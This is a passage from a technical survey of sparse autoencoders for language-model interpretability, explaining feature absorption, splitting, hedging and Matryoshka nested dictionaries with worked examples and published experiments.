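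A clean split is less troublesome. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found two features for tokens that begin with L, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. Each has a simple description, and together they cover the category. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) puts the difference in terms of sets. In a split, the specific features fire on inputs that barely overlap and that together make up the inputs of the old broad feature. In absorption, the broad feature fails to fire on part of a narrower concept that lies inside its own. It still looks like a feature for the whole category, but it has a hole. (*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for almost the opposite outcome, in which the dictionary keeps the shared direction and loses the specific ones.)

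### Why a hole makes the dictionary sparser

In the previous section's punctuation example, the broad feature disappeared entirely because punctuation never occurred without one of the two specific marks. Suppose instead that the parent property often occurs alone, so that 60% of tokens have the activation $\mathbf{p}$ and 40% have $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, where $\mathbf{c}$ is a child property that never occurs without the parent. The vectors $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are perpendicular and have length 1. Two dictionaries, each with two features, can reconstruct every activation perfectly.

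| Decoder directions | Active on $\mathbf{p}$ | Active on $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ | Average number active (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ | parent feature | both features | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 |
| $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ | parent feature | child feature only | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.0 |

Both rows have zero reconstruction error, so they differ only in sparsity, and the dictionary with the hole is sparser. Its L1 penalty is also lower, but by a smaller margin. If the decoder directions must have length 1, the child feature has to fire with strength 1.41 to rebuild $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, so the penalty falls only from $1.4\lambda$ to $1.17\lambda$.

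The parent feature can stay silent while $\mathbf{p}$ is present because its encoder direction need not equal its decoder direction. With the encoder direction $\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{c}$, its score is 1 on $\mathbf{p}$ and $1-1=0$ on $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$. Chanin and colleagues prove that an SAE can move to this arrangement gradually. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and give the two features these directions:

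$$\mathbf{e}_1 = \mathbf{p} - \delta\mathbf{c}, \quad \mathbf{d}_1 = \mathbf{p}, \qquad \mathbf{e}_2 = \mathbf{c}, \quad \mathbf{d}_2 = \mathbf{c} + \delta\mathbf{p} .$$

On $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, the features fire with strengths $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is $(1-\delta)\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c} + \delta\mathbf{p} = \mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ for any $\delta$. The activations sum to $2-\delta$, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. The proof lets the length of $\mathbf{d}_2$ exceed 1. With its length fixed, the loss still falls, but by less. The argument compares only dictionaries of this form, and the general conditions for absorption are more complicated.

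Trained SAEs behaved the same way on artificial data. Chanin and colleagues built activations from four perpendicular directions and trained an SAE with four features. When the four properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When the second property occurred only with the first, the first feature stopped firing on inputs that had both. BatchTopK has no L1 penalty, but it produced the same pattern in a slightly larger test. An activation saved on one input can be used to improve the reconstruction of another.

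The parent feature sometimes still fires at reduced strength on inputs that contain the child, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. The calculation above assumes that parent and child always have equal strength, but they also let the parent's strength vary a little. On an input where both had strength 1, the child feature fired at 1.27 and the parent feature at 0.22, supplying the part of $\mathbf{p}$ that the child feature did not. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, the parent feature stopped firing. In another test, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent feature fired at 0.67 on inputs with both. Peng and colleagues rely on separately varying strengths to preserve broad features, and these results suggest that a small amount of variation is not enough.

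### The first-letter experiment

To find where a broad feature fails to fire in a real dictionary, a researcher must know where it should fire. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word as their concept because it leaves no room for dispute. They first posted the work in 2024 and gave an oral presentation of it at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in December 2025.

The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Each prompt gives a few words with their first letters, then a word whose first letter the model must supply. The activations come from the token of that last word, before the model has answered. For each letter, the researchers used labelled examples to train a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. They kept 20% of the words for testing. They treated the probe's output as the ground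 truth for whether the activation contains the letter, and its weights as the ground truth for the direction in which the model represents it.

They then looked for the SAE feature that best matched each probe and measured its precision (the share of its firings that are correct) and its recall (the share of correct cases on which it fires). In every dictionary, the features scored lower than the probes on F1, which combines precision and recall. Features were precise but missed many words when L0 was low, while those in dictionaries with a high L0 missed few words but often fired on wrong ones.

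Low recall alone doesn't prove absorption, because the letter may have split into several features. To check for splitting, the researchers used k-sparse probes, which are classifiers that may use only $k$ features. If increasing $k$ by one raised F1 by more than 0.03, they treated the added feature as part of a split. For L, the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08, so they counted both the capital and lower-case features as main features for that letter.

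One case shows what remains after this correction. A layer-3 dictionary with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59 has a feature for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. This feature doesn't fire on "short", but another feature, for variants of the word "short", does. The "short" feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

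Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses that small component by ablation, which means setting a feature's activation to zero and measuring how far the model's preference for the correct letter falls. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect of any feature. When they removed the S direction from the feature and repeated the ablation, the effect vanished. So the model's knowledge that "short" starts with S had been passing through the "short" feature. This is stronger evidence than a similarity between two directions, because it shows that the absorbed component affects the model's answer.

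Their absorption metric automates this check. It takes words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features are silent, and estimates the effect of ablating each active feature. A word counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the runner-up by at least 1.0 on the scale of the model's output scores. Then

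$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words the probe classifies correctly}} .$$

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They regard the rate as a conservative estimate, because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorption or where the main feature still fires weakly. The measurement also works only up to layer 17 of this model. By about layer 18, the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write the answer, so ablating features at the original word no longer has much effect.

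### How the rate changes with dictionary size and sparsity

Chanin and colleagues applied the metric to the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, which cover a range of L0 values. They found more absorption in the wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. The absorption rate showed no clear trend across layers and differed a lot from letter to letter. They also trained dictionaries with an L1 penalty for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK dictionaries for the Llama model, and found absorption in these too.

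A higher L0 reduces absorption but doesn't fully solve the problem, because the letter features then become less precise. A smaller dictionary also reduces absorption, but it loses the specific features that the larger dictionary was meant to add.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for SAEs, later found the same effect of size. It compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features across seven designs, and absorption grew with size in all of them, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues report an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40, compared with 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE. More recently, *C$^{2}$R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues) still described absorption as widespread in large dictionaries.

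### Absorption scores that run in opposite directions

The figures from SAEBench do not come from the original metric. Karvonen and colleagues dropped the ablation step so that the test would work at every layer, and they allowed for partial absorption and for several absorbing features at once. For each word, they measure how much of the probe's direction the main features contribute to the reconstruction ($M$) and how much other features contribute ($A$). If the main features do not account for all of the letter's direction in the activation, the word's score is

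$$\frac{A}{A+M} ,$$

and otherwise it is zero. The final score is the average over the words that the probe classifies correctly. In the artificial example above, where the parent feature fired at 0.22, the child feature supplied the remaining 0.78 of the parent direction. The score for that input is therefore about 0.78, whereas the original metric would not count it at all, because the parent feature still fires.

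The revised metric may instead overcount absorption. By default, it counts any active feature with a positive projection on the probe's direction as absorbing, however small its contribution. If the main feature is inactive, a word can score 1 even though the other features barely represent its first letter. Part of a high score could therefore come from ordinary interference between overlapping directions.

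The measured absorption rate depends heavily on how absorption is defined. For one Mistral 7B dictionary, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) reports a rate of 17.0% if only complete holes count and 66.1% if partial ones count too.

Readers also have to check whether a high published score is good or bad. Karvonen and colleagues plot one minus the absorption score, so that higher is better, as in their other tests. *Feature Hedging* (2025) and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) use the same benchmark but report the absorption score itself, so lower is better. A value of 0.9 therefore means little absorption in the first convention and a lot in the second.

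### What spelling cannot show about meaning

The first-letter task remains a common test, and *Tree SAE* (2026) follows the same procedure. But spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy, because the word "short" begins with S in every sentence. Whether a sentence is a threat or a joke depends on context, and people disagree about borderline cases. A specific meaning may also occur without the broad one, and in the artificial data this weakened absorption. The absorbing features in the spelling task are mostly for single words, but features for topics, styles or situations could take over cases from a semantic feature.

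SAEBench draws its words from the model's vocabulary rather than from running text, so a feature's failure to fire on a rare word counts as much as a failure on a common one. A rate of 20% for first letters therefore doesn't imply that a feature for deception misses 20% of deceptive statements.

Dalili and Mahdavi extended the test beyond spelling to ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, animals and colours, with examples from natural text. In GPT-2 Small, the three SAE designs with one direction per feature had a mean absorption of 46% to 55%. BatchTopK had the fewest complete holes on letters, but a different design did best on the families, so results on spelling may not predict results on meaning.

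These family scores are harder to interpret than the letter scores. For example, an SAE may divide the circle of months among features that each cover a few months. The absorption score could then be high even though there was never a broad month feature. Dalili and Mahdavi attribute the problem to concepts that need more than one dimension, which is a different cause from a parent and child that occur together.

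### The "female words" feature that skips "Lily" and "Sue"

The female-words feature in the 300-feature TinyStories dictionary responds to meaning more than to spelling. Its close match in the 1,000-feature dictionary often does not activate on "Lily" and "Sue", which have their own features there.

The LessWrong post *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives a plausible account of how specific features take over cases from broad ones during training. At first, one feature begins to learn female words and another begins to learn "Lily". Since the female direction is always present when "Lily" appears, the SAE can use one active feature instead of two by adding that direction to the "Lily" feature's decoder direction. The female-words feature then stops firing on "Lily".

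On "Lily", only the specific feature now contains the female direction, as with punctuation in the earlier example. If every common name eventually gets its own feature, no general feature for female names remains. On this account, a hole can be an early stage of a full split. The evidence is a hand-picked example from a very small model, so it illustrates absorption of a semantic feature but doesn't establish how common it is.

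### Using a feature with holes as a detector

In the 60/40 example, suppose the parent feature is used to detect the parent property. Every input it flags has the property, but it misses 40% of the inputs that do. It always misses the same kind of input, so more data will not average out the error. For example, an analyst who used the female-words feature to count female characters in children's stories would undercount those whose names are common enough to have their own features.

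Researchers usually inspect a feature by reading the inputs on which it fires most strongly and writing a description that fits them. Those inputs may all be female words, but they don't show that "Lily" is missing. To find the hole, researchers have to test inputs on which the feature should fire but doesn't.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, built such a test. They gave a language model examples that activate a feature, asked it to write similar texts, and measured how often the feature fired on the new texts. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million features, 1,347 of the features they tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The quality of the new texts doesn't explain these failures, because human judges rated 79% of the texts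 that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

Only about 6% of the interpretable features did this badly, which is less alarming than the letter results. But Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the features they sampled from this dictionary, mostly because the features were rare or stopped firing when the researchers shortened the text, so the remaining features may score better than typical ones. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, across seven SAE designs. Absorption is one possible cause of low sensitivity, but the test does not distinguish it from other causes.

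Holes also affect attempts to change what a model does. Switching off the feature for S leaves the S direction in place on "short", because the "short" feature supplies it. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma name a wrong first letter by switching off the feature for the true letter and switching on the feature for another. This worked better in the 16,000-feature dictionaries than in the 65,000-feature ones. Even where the average effect was large, the edit completely changed the model's answer for some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, but the experiment doesn't prove it was the cause.

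A detector can recover the lost cases by including the absorbing features, but its designer has to know which features those are, and a broad concept may have a great many. If labelled examples are available, a linear probe on the original activations is simpler, and for first letters it outperformed any individual SAE feature. The absorption score does not count false alarms, which were common for the letter features in dictionaries with a high L0, so a low score does not show that a broad feature is reliable, although *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* interprets it that way. Anyone who depends on a feature to catch every case needs to measure its precision and recall on that concept directly.

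## When splitting, absorption and merging are the optimal solution

A dictionary's broad features may have holes because training used too little data or the optimiser stopped early. The loss itself may also cause holes, in which case even a perfectly trained dictionary would have them. The proof by Chanin and colleagues suggests that the loss is the cause, but, as Shi and colleagues note, it does not establish that the best possible dictionary has a hole.

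We can work through most of the theory with a small dataset. Suppose 60% of activations are zero, 30% equal $\mathbf{p}$ and 10% equal $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ stands for "dog", and $\mathbf{c}$ for whatever distinguishes labradors from other dogs. Both $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are unit vectors, they are perpendicular, and the decoder bias is zero.

### Why a parent and its child cannot both stay intact

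In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet, whatever process produced the data. The analysis leaves out the encoder and sets the feature activations to whatever non-negative values minimise the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. The decoder directions have length 1. A real encoder can at best match these values, so the results describe an SAE with no training failures.

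A person would want a dictionary with the directions $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, but that dictionary is not optimal. As in the absorption proof, tilting the labrador feature's direction slightly towards $\mathbf{p}$ lets the dog feature fire more weakly on labradors, which lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

This works because the dog feature is active whenever the labrador feature is, so there is always some dog activation to remove. If the labrador feature sometimes fired while the dog feature was off, the same change would require a negative activation, which the SAE doesn't allow. This kind of change is therefore ruled out only if each feature sometimes fires without the other.

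Dorrell's condition makes this exact. Let $m_j$ be the average activation of feature $j$ over all inputs. For any two features $i$ and $j$ in an optimal dictionary,

$$\min_{\mathbf{x}:\, f_i = 0} \frac{f_j(\mathbf{x})}{m_j} \;\le\; 1 - \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) \;\le\; \max_{\mathbf{x}:\, f_i = 0} \frac{f_j(\mathbf{x})}{m_j} .$$

The minimum and maximum are taken over the inputs on which feature $i$ is off. The full condition covers all the other features at once. The values $1-\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)$, one for each other feature $j$, form a point that must lie in the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the points produced by the inputs with $f_i=0$.

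For the dog data, with $i$ as the dog feature and $j$ as the labrador feature, the condition gives:

| Decoder directions | Range of $f_j/m_j$ while the dog feature is off | $1-\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)$ | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ | 0 only | 1 | No |
| $\mathbf{p}$ and $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 to 10 | 0.29 | Yes |

Changing the angle between the directions doesn't help the first dictionary. As long as the labrador feature never fires without the dog feature, the range contains only 0, and the condition holds only if the two directions are identical.

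Splitting and absorption meet the condition because the resulting features do not fire together. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the above". Mutually exclusive features with perpendicular directions satisfy the condition if some inputs activate none of them. If at least half of all inputs activate none of them, the features satisfy the condition at any angle.

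A similar argument shows where splitting ends if the dictionary can grow without limit. When two features reconstruct an activation, a single feature pointing in the activation's direction can always replace them, with a lower L1 penalty. In the limit, each ray of data, meaning each direction from the decoder bias in which activations lie, can have its own feature. The dog data has only two rays, $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, so no dictionary of any size improves on the absorbed one. Real activations point in a vast number of directions, so splitting could continue far beyond the size of any dictionary trained so far.

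These results seem to conflict with those of Peng and colleagues, who argue that broad features survive when the strengths of parent and child vary separately. Under an L1 penalty, varying strengths don't prevent absorption, but they can keep it mild. If the child can be up to three times as strong as the parent, the labrador direction can tilt only as far as $\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{p}/3$ before the dog feature reaches zero on $\mathbf{p}+3\mathbf{c}$. On $3\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, the dog feature still fires at 2.67 instead of 3. Peng and colleagues also fixed the number of active features, so weakening a feature without turning it off had no benefit.

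### Testing the condition on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE with 24,576 features for GPT-2 Small, using about 65,000 tokens of the kind of web text it was trained on. Among the 3,700 features active on more than 0.5% of tokens, none of the 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. With a lower cutoff, there were 77 million pairs, and again none violated it.

The theory predicts this, but the test is easy to pass. The upper bound is a maximum, so a single token on which the child fires without its parent can be enough to pass. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient. The partly absorbed parent feature that fired at 0.67 in one of Chanin and colleagues' experiments could pass, because its child sometimes occurred alone.

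The same SAE did fail on other data, so failure is possible. When Dorrell applied it to activations from layer 4 instead of layer 8, 146 pairs violated the condition, and at layer 6, 22 pairs did. It also failed on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One of its features responds to foreign words inside English text. On French Wikipedia, this feature is active so often that a feature for "as" and "like" never fires without it and so looks like its child. On the English web text, the features that appeared as children in the French and German cases fired almost entirely without their supposed parents. Co-activation can therefore suggest a hierarchy that reflects the choice of test data rather than how the model organises concepts.

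An ordinary L1 loss will not preserve a child feature that fires only when its parent does, which is the main consequence for anyone who wants a hierarchical dictionary. Dorrell's proof covers only L1 penalties, but the earlier 60/40 example shows that penalising the number of active features also favours a hole.

### When the parent direction replaces its children

*HiPACE* gives a formula for the opposite case, in which the dictionary keeps the parent direction and drops the specific features. The paper also calls this "absorption", but in the first-letter sense of the term, the dictionary keeps the specific features and the broad one fails to fire on some inputs where it should. "Parent coding" is a clearer name for the outcome in *HiPACE*.

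The setting is a family of concepts, such as fruits, with a parent direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1. Child $i$ has the direction $\mathbf{v}+\alpha\mathbf{r}_i$, where the vectors $\mathbf{r}_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$ and to each other. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ from one another. If $k$ of them are present at once, as when a text mentions both apples and bananas, the activation is

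$$\mathbf{x} = k\mathbf{v} + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{r}_i ,$$

where $S$ is the set of children present. The loss is the squared error plus a charge of $\lambda$ for each active feature, however strongly it fires.

A dictionary with one feature per child rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ exactly using $k$ active features, at a cost of $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only the parent direction uses one active feature, but it leaves out the differences between the children, which have a squared length of $\alpha^2 k$. Its cost is $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$. Parent coding is at least as cheap when

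$$\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1} .$$

With $k=2$ and $\alpha^2=0.5$, the threshold is $\lambda_c = 0.5 \times 2/1 = 1$.

| $\lambda$ | Cost of child coding | Cost of parent coding | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 | Children |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Equal |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 | Parent |

Parent coding becomes favorable when the sparsity penalty is high, when the children are similar, or when many of them occur together. If only one child is present, parent coding never has the lower loss, because its loss is $\alpha^2+\lambda$ and that of child coding is only $\lambda$. The formula therefore doesn't apply to a token that concerns a single fruit, whereas first-letter absorption needs only one child at a time.

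The formula also compares only two kinds of dictionary. *HiPACE* considers a mixture of the parent direction and some of the vectors $\mathbf{r}_i$, and shows that it never beats both of the others. But a dictionary could also have a feature for "apple and banana" along $2\mathbf{v}+\alpha(\mathbf{r}_1+\mathbf{r}_2)$. That feature would reconstruct the activation exactly with a loss of $\lambda$, which is lower than the loss with either kind of dictionary. A family of eight children has only 28 such pairs, so a large dictionary has room for them. The threshold is more informative about dictionaries too small to hold such combinations.

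### How well the threshold survives testing

The researchers first checked the formula on artificial data, for 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$. In every case, the value of $\lambda$ at which parent coding had the lower cost on half of the samples was within about 5% of the prediction. The check compared the two costs from which the formula is derived and involved no training, so it mainly confirms that one typical value of $k$ can stand in for a mixture of values.

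They also trained TopK SAEs on 16 of the combinations. In 12 of them, the switch to parent coding happened within one step of the predicted number of active features. In the other four, which had families of 16 children, the dictionaries kept a parent direction alongside directions for the children.

To test a real model, they used public TopK SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model, and noun families from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They preregistered the main test, fixing the measure and the pass mark before running it. For each of 50 families, they estimated the threshold from the model's activations and measured how many of the child words had the same strongest feature. Families with a high threshold should resist parent coding, so the pass mark was a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower between the two measurements. The correlation was +0.41, so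 the test clearly failed, and the sign was the opposite of the one predicted. Repeating the test on a different part of the same model and on the larger Pythia-410m gave +0.12 and +0.49.

The researchers traced the positive correlation mainly to family size, since in a small family a single feature is more likely to be strongest for most members by chance. Correcting for this left correlations near zero, which explains the wrong sign but still doesn't support the theory.

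They then developed another measure on the same 50 families. It is how closely the dictionary's decoder directions match the parent direction, minus the average match for the children. After controlling for family size, its correlation with the predicted threshold was −0.681 at layer 6 and −0.933 at layer 11. They estimated the family's direction differently at the two layers.

The researchers chose these measures after seeing the data, so the important test is the one on new families, for which they left the whole procedure unchanged. The correlations were −0.605 over 75 families at layer 6 and −0.914 over 41 families at layer 11. As a control, they replaced the true children with words from other families. The real correlations lay outside the range of correlations from 500 such random groupings, giving $p=0.002$, the lowest value 500 draws allow.

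So the second measure captures something about real word families that also holds for unseen ones. The preregistered prediction still fails, however, and the measure tests the theory only indirectly. The threshold estimate uses the total number of children in a family, although the formula requires the number present at once, and the random groupings do not match the real families in word frequency. In an intervention, adding the parent direction to the model's activations raised its preference for words of the parent category by a median of 0.0523, but adding a child direction had exactly the same effect. The direction affects the model's output, but this experiment can't show whether it belongs to the parent or the child.

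### What a dictionary does when it is too small

Parent coding discards the differences between children. A small dictionary can also mix part of a missing concept into a feature for another concept, which is called feature hedging. *Feature Hedging* attributes this to the reconstruction error, because a small error on many inputs can add less to the total than a large error on a few.

The dog data shows how, if the dictionary has room for only one feature. Let its encoder and decoder share the direction $\mathbf{d} = \cos\varphi\,\mathbf{p} + \sin\varphi\,\mathbf{c}$, where $\varphi$ is the angle by which it leans towards "labrador". The average squared error over all inputs is

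$$0.3\sin^2\varphi + 0.1\,(1-\sin 2\varphi) .$$

At $\varphi=0$ the feature represents "dog" alone, and the error is 0.1. A small lean lowers the error on labradors in proportion to $\varphi$ but raises the error on other dogs only in proportion to $\varphi^2$, so a small enough lean always reduces the total error. The total error is lowest when $\varphi$ is about 17 degrees.

| Decoder direction | Squared error on $\mathbf{p}$ | Squared error on $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ | Average over all inputs |
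|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{p}$ | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| $0.96\,\mathbf{p} + 0.29\,\mathbf{c}$ | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

The better dictionary has a single feature that mixes "dog" with a little "labrador", rather than a separate feature for each. This feature adds a little "labrador" to the reconstruction of every poodle. A stronger sparsity penalty hardly helps, because the feature already activates on labradors and mixing in "labrador" doesn't make it activate on any more inputs.

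If the dictionary gets a second feature, absorption replaces hedging. The best two directions are then $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ (scaled to length 1), as in the earlier table. On the same data, the smaller dictionary has a mixed feature and the larger one has a feature with a hole, and neither contains the intended pair $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$. Dorrell similarly concludes that if an optimal L1 dictionary has a "dog" feature but no "labrador" feature, the "dog" direction must include some of the "labrador" direction, even if the two concepts have perpendicular directions.

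The two distortions leave different traces. Absorption changes only the parent's encoder direction, while hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way.

Trained SAEs followed this pattern on artificial data. In one test, the parent occurred on 25% of inputs and the child on a fifth of those. The single feature's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent, close to the 0.24 predicted by the calculation above. Hedging also occurs without a hierarchy. When two concepts were positively correlated but could each occur alone, the single feature mixed them under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. When the concepts were negatively correlated, the feature included a negative amount of the other concept, and a stronger penalty made no difference. SAEs with two features recovered both concepts in both cases, so enough features can prevent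 hedging between concepts that are merely correlated. A strict hierarchy still leads to absorption even with enough features.

The decoder bias can hedge as well, because it is always on and so behaves like a parent of every concept. When the two concepts were independent, the one feature was correct, but the bias contained the missing concept with strength 0.2, which is how often that concept occurred.

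### Looking for hedging in a language model

The true concepts in a language model are unknown, so the researchers tested for hedging indirectly. If an existing feature contains part of a missing concept, giving that concept its own feature should remove that part from the existing one. The researchers added 64 features to SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and continued training them, along with copies without the added features, on the same tokens. They then measured how much the existing features' decoder directions differed between the two versions along the new features' directions, and subtracted the amount expected for random directions.

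This score was far higher in small dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 features or fewer. It fell as dictionary size grew from 128 to 65,536 features but never reached zero, so even the largest dictionaries seem to lack concepts that their existing features partly cover.

In a single case, adding one feature to a dictionary of 8,192 produced a feature that responded to links to CSS stylesheets, the files that control how a web page looks. The old feature that lost most of the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that mainly introduces such links but has other uses too. This is consistent with hedging, where a parent feature includes part of its most common child's direction.

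The score measures only movement, though, which doesn't prove that the old feature was wrong. Shi and colleagues point out that a model may itself merge correlated concepts. A dictionary that copies the merged direction would then describe the model correctly, even if it differs from a person's list of concepts. Deciding which description is right would require evidence about how the model uses the concepts.

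A smaller dictionary has fewer absorption holes, but hedging makes its features more mixed. The same trade-off affects the small inner levels of nested dictionaries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that SAEs also mix correlated concepts if L0 is too low and learn other mixed solutions if it is too high. They judge that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low, so adding features without also changing L0 may not be enough.

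### Would more data or better training help?

More data of the same kind would not remove these distortions. The calculations for the dog data use exact frequencies, equivalent to unlimited data, and the loss still favours a hole or a mixture. Shi and colleagues describe a similar result by Makelov and colleagues for data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. For a wide range of penalties, a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. This also holds for unlimited data, so the loss can favour splitting even when there is no finer structure. Data containing the child without the parent could help, but no such inputs exist in a strict hierarchy.

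Better optimisation can still help, because training does get stuck in practice. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that absorbed patterns can be partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss. Training can stop there even though a better dictionary exists. Restarting dead features lowered the final loss of an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests the optimiser had been stuck.

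But a lower loss doesn't guarantee that a broad feature stays intact. In Tang and colleagues' example, the "dog" feature stands for several breeds, and their theorem doesn't show that keeping the breeds together gives a lower loss than separating one of them. They also prove that a dictionary can reach zero on their simplified loss without recovering any true concept. Their remedy, feature anchoring, ties some features to directions that are already known. With anchoring, a BatchTopK SAE recovered 89.4% of the remaining directions on artificial data, up from 84.8%. That score counts directions, so a feature with the right direction would count as recovered even if it failed to fire on some of its cases.

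Making training more repeatable solves a separate problem. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that separate training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries, and proposes changes that improve both stability and reconstruction. But if the best dictionary has a hole, a more stable method may produce the same hole in every run.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the best SAE recovers every true concept if the dictionary is large enough, no two concept directions point even partly the same way, and concepts are so rare that two almost never occur together. A hierarchy breaks the last condition because, for example, the concept "dog" occurs whenever "labrador" does.

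The remaining option is to change the training loss. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to losses that measure sparsity separately for each input. With such a loss, the sparsity penalty for a labrador is the same whether or not the dog feature fired on an earlier poodle. *C²R* therefore adds a term that compares feature activations across a batch to encourage the SAE to use features consistently. This reduced both splitting and absorption without making reconstruction worse.

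## Nested dictionaries trained together: Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

A punctuation feature can stop firing on commas when there is a separate comma feature, because training always uses the two together to reconstruct the input. If the punctuation feature also had to reconstruct commas without the comma feature, failing to fire on them would increase the loss.

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is one SAE with several smaller ones inside it. Each smaller SAE consists of the first $m$ features of the full dictionary, for a different value of $m$, and is trained to reconstruct the activation on its own. Bussmann and colleagues adapted the method from Matryoshka representation learning, which trains vectors whose first few coordinates also work as a shorter vector.

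### The nested loss and one training step

Let the nested sizes be $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_r = M$, where $M$ is the size of the full dictionary. The loss adds up one reconstruction error for each size:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{t=1}^{r} \Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \Big( \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{m_t} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big) \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

The term for $m_r$ is the ordinary reconstruction error of the full dictionary, and the terms for the smaller sizes are new. Gao and colleagues introduced the extra loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ to revive dead features, and $\alpha$ is its weight.

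The main experiment by Bussmann and colleagues used 65,536 features and five nested sizes: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. One training step runs like this:

1. The encoder computes all the raw scores for a batch of activations, and BatchTopK keeps the largest ones across the whole dictionary.
2. Starting from the decoder bias, the program adds the terms of the first 2,048 features and records the squared error.
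3. It adds the terms of the next 4,096 features, records the error again, and continues until all the features are included.
4. It sums the five errors, adds the loss for dead features, and updates the encoder and decoder together.

Training with five levels takes about 50% more time, rather than five times as much, because the encoder runs only once per step and each reconstruction builds on the one before. All features share the same $B \times K$ places, with no separate sparsity limit for each level.

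Each of the first 2,048 features contributes to all five errors, but each of the last 34,816 contributes to only one. The early features therefore have to be useful on many inputs, while the later ones can specialise in reducing the remaining error.

In their small experiments, Bussmann and colleagues drew new prefix lengths for each batch from a truncated Pareto distribution, which favours short prefixes, and always included the full dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, random prefixes did about as well as fixed ones but slightly worse on two benchmark tasks, and they may complicate training on several processors. The main experiment therefore used fixed sizes.

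### Why a hole now raises the loss

The 60/40 example from the discussion of absorption illustrates the effect of nested training. In that example, 60% of tokens have the activation $\mathbf{p}$, 40% have $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, and the dictionary has a parent feature and a child feature. Suppose the parent feature has direction $\mathbf{p}$ and is the only feature in the inner dictionary. At each of the two levels, the nested loss adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every active feature.

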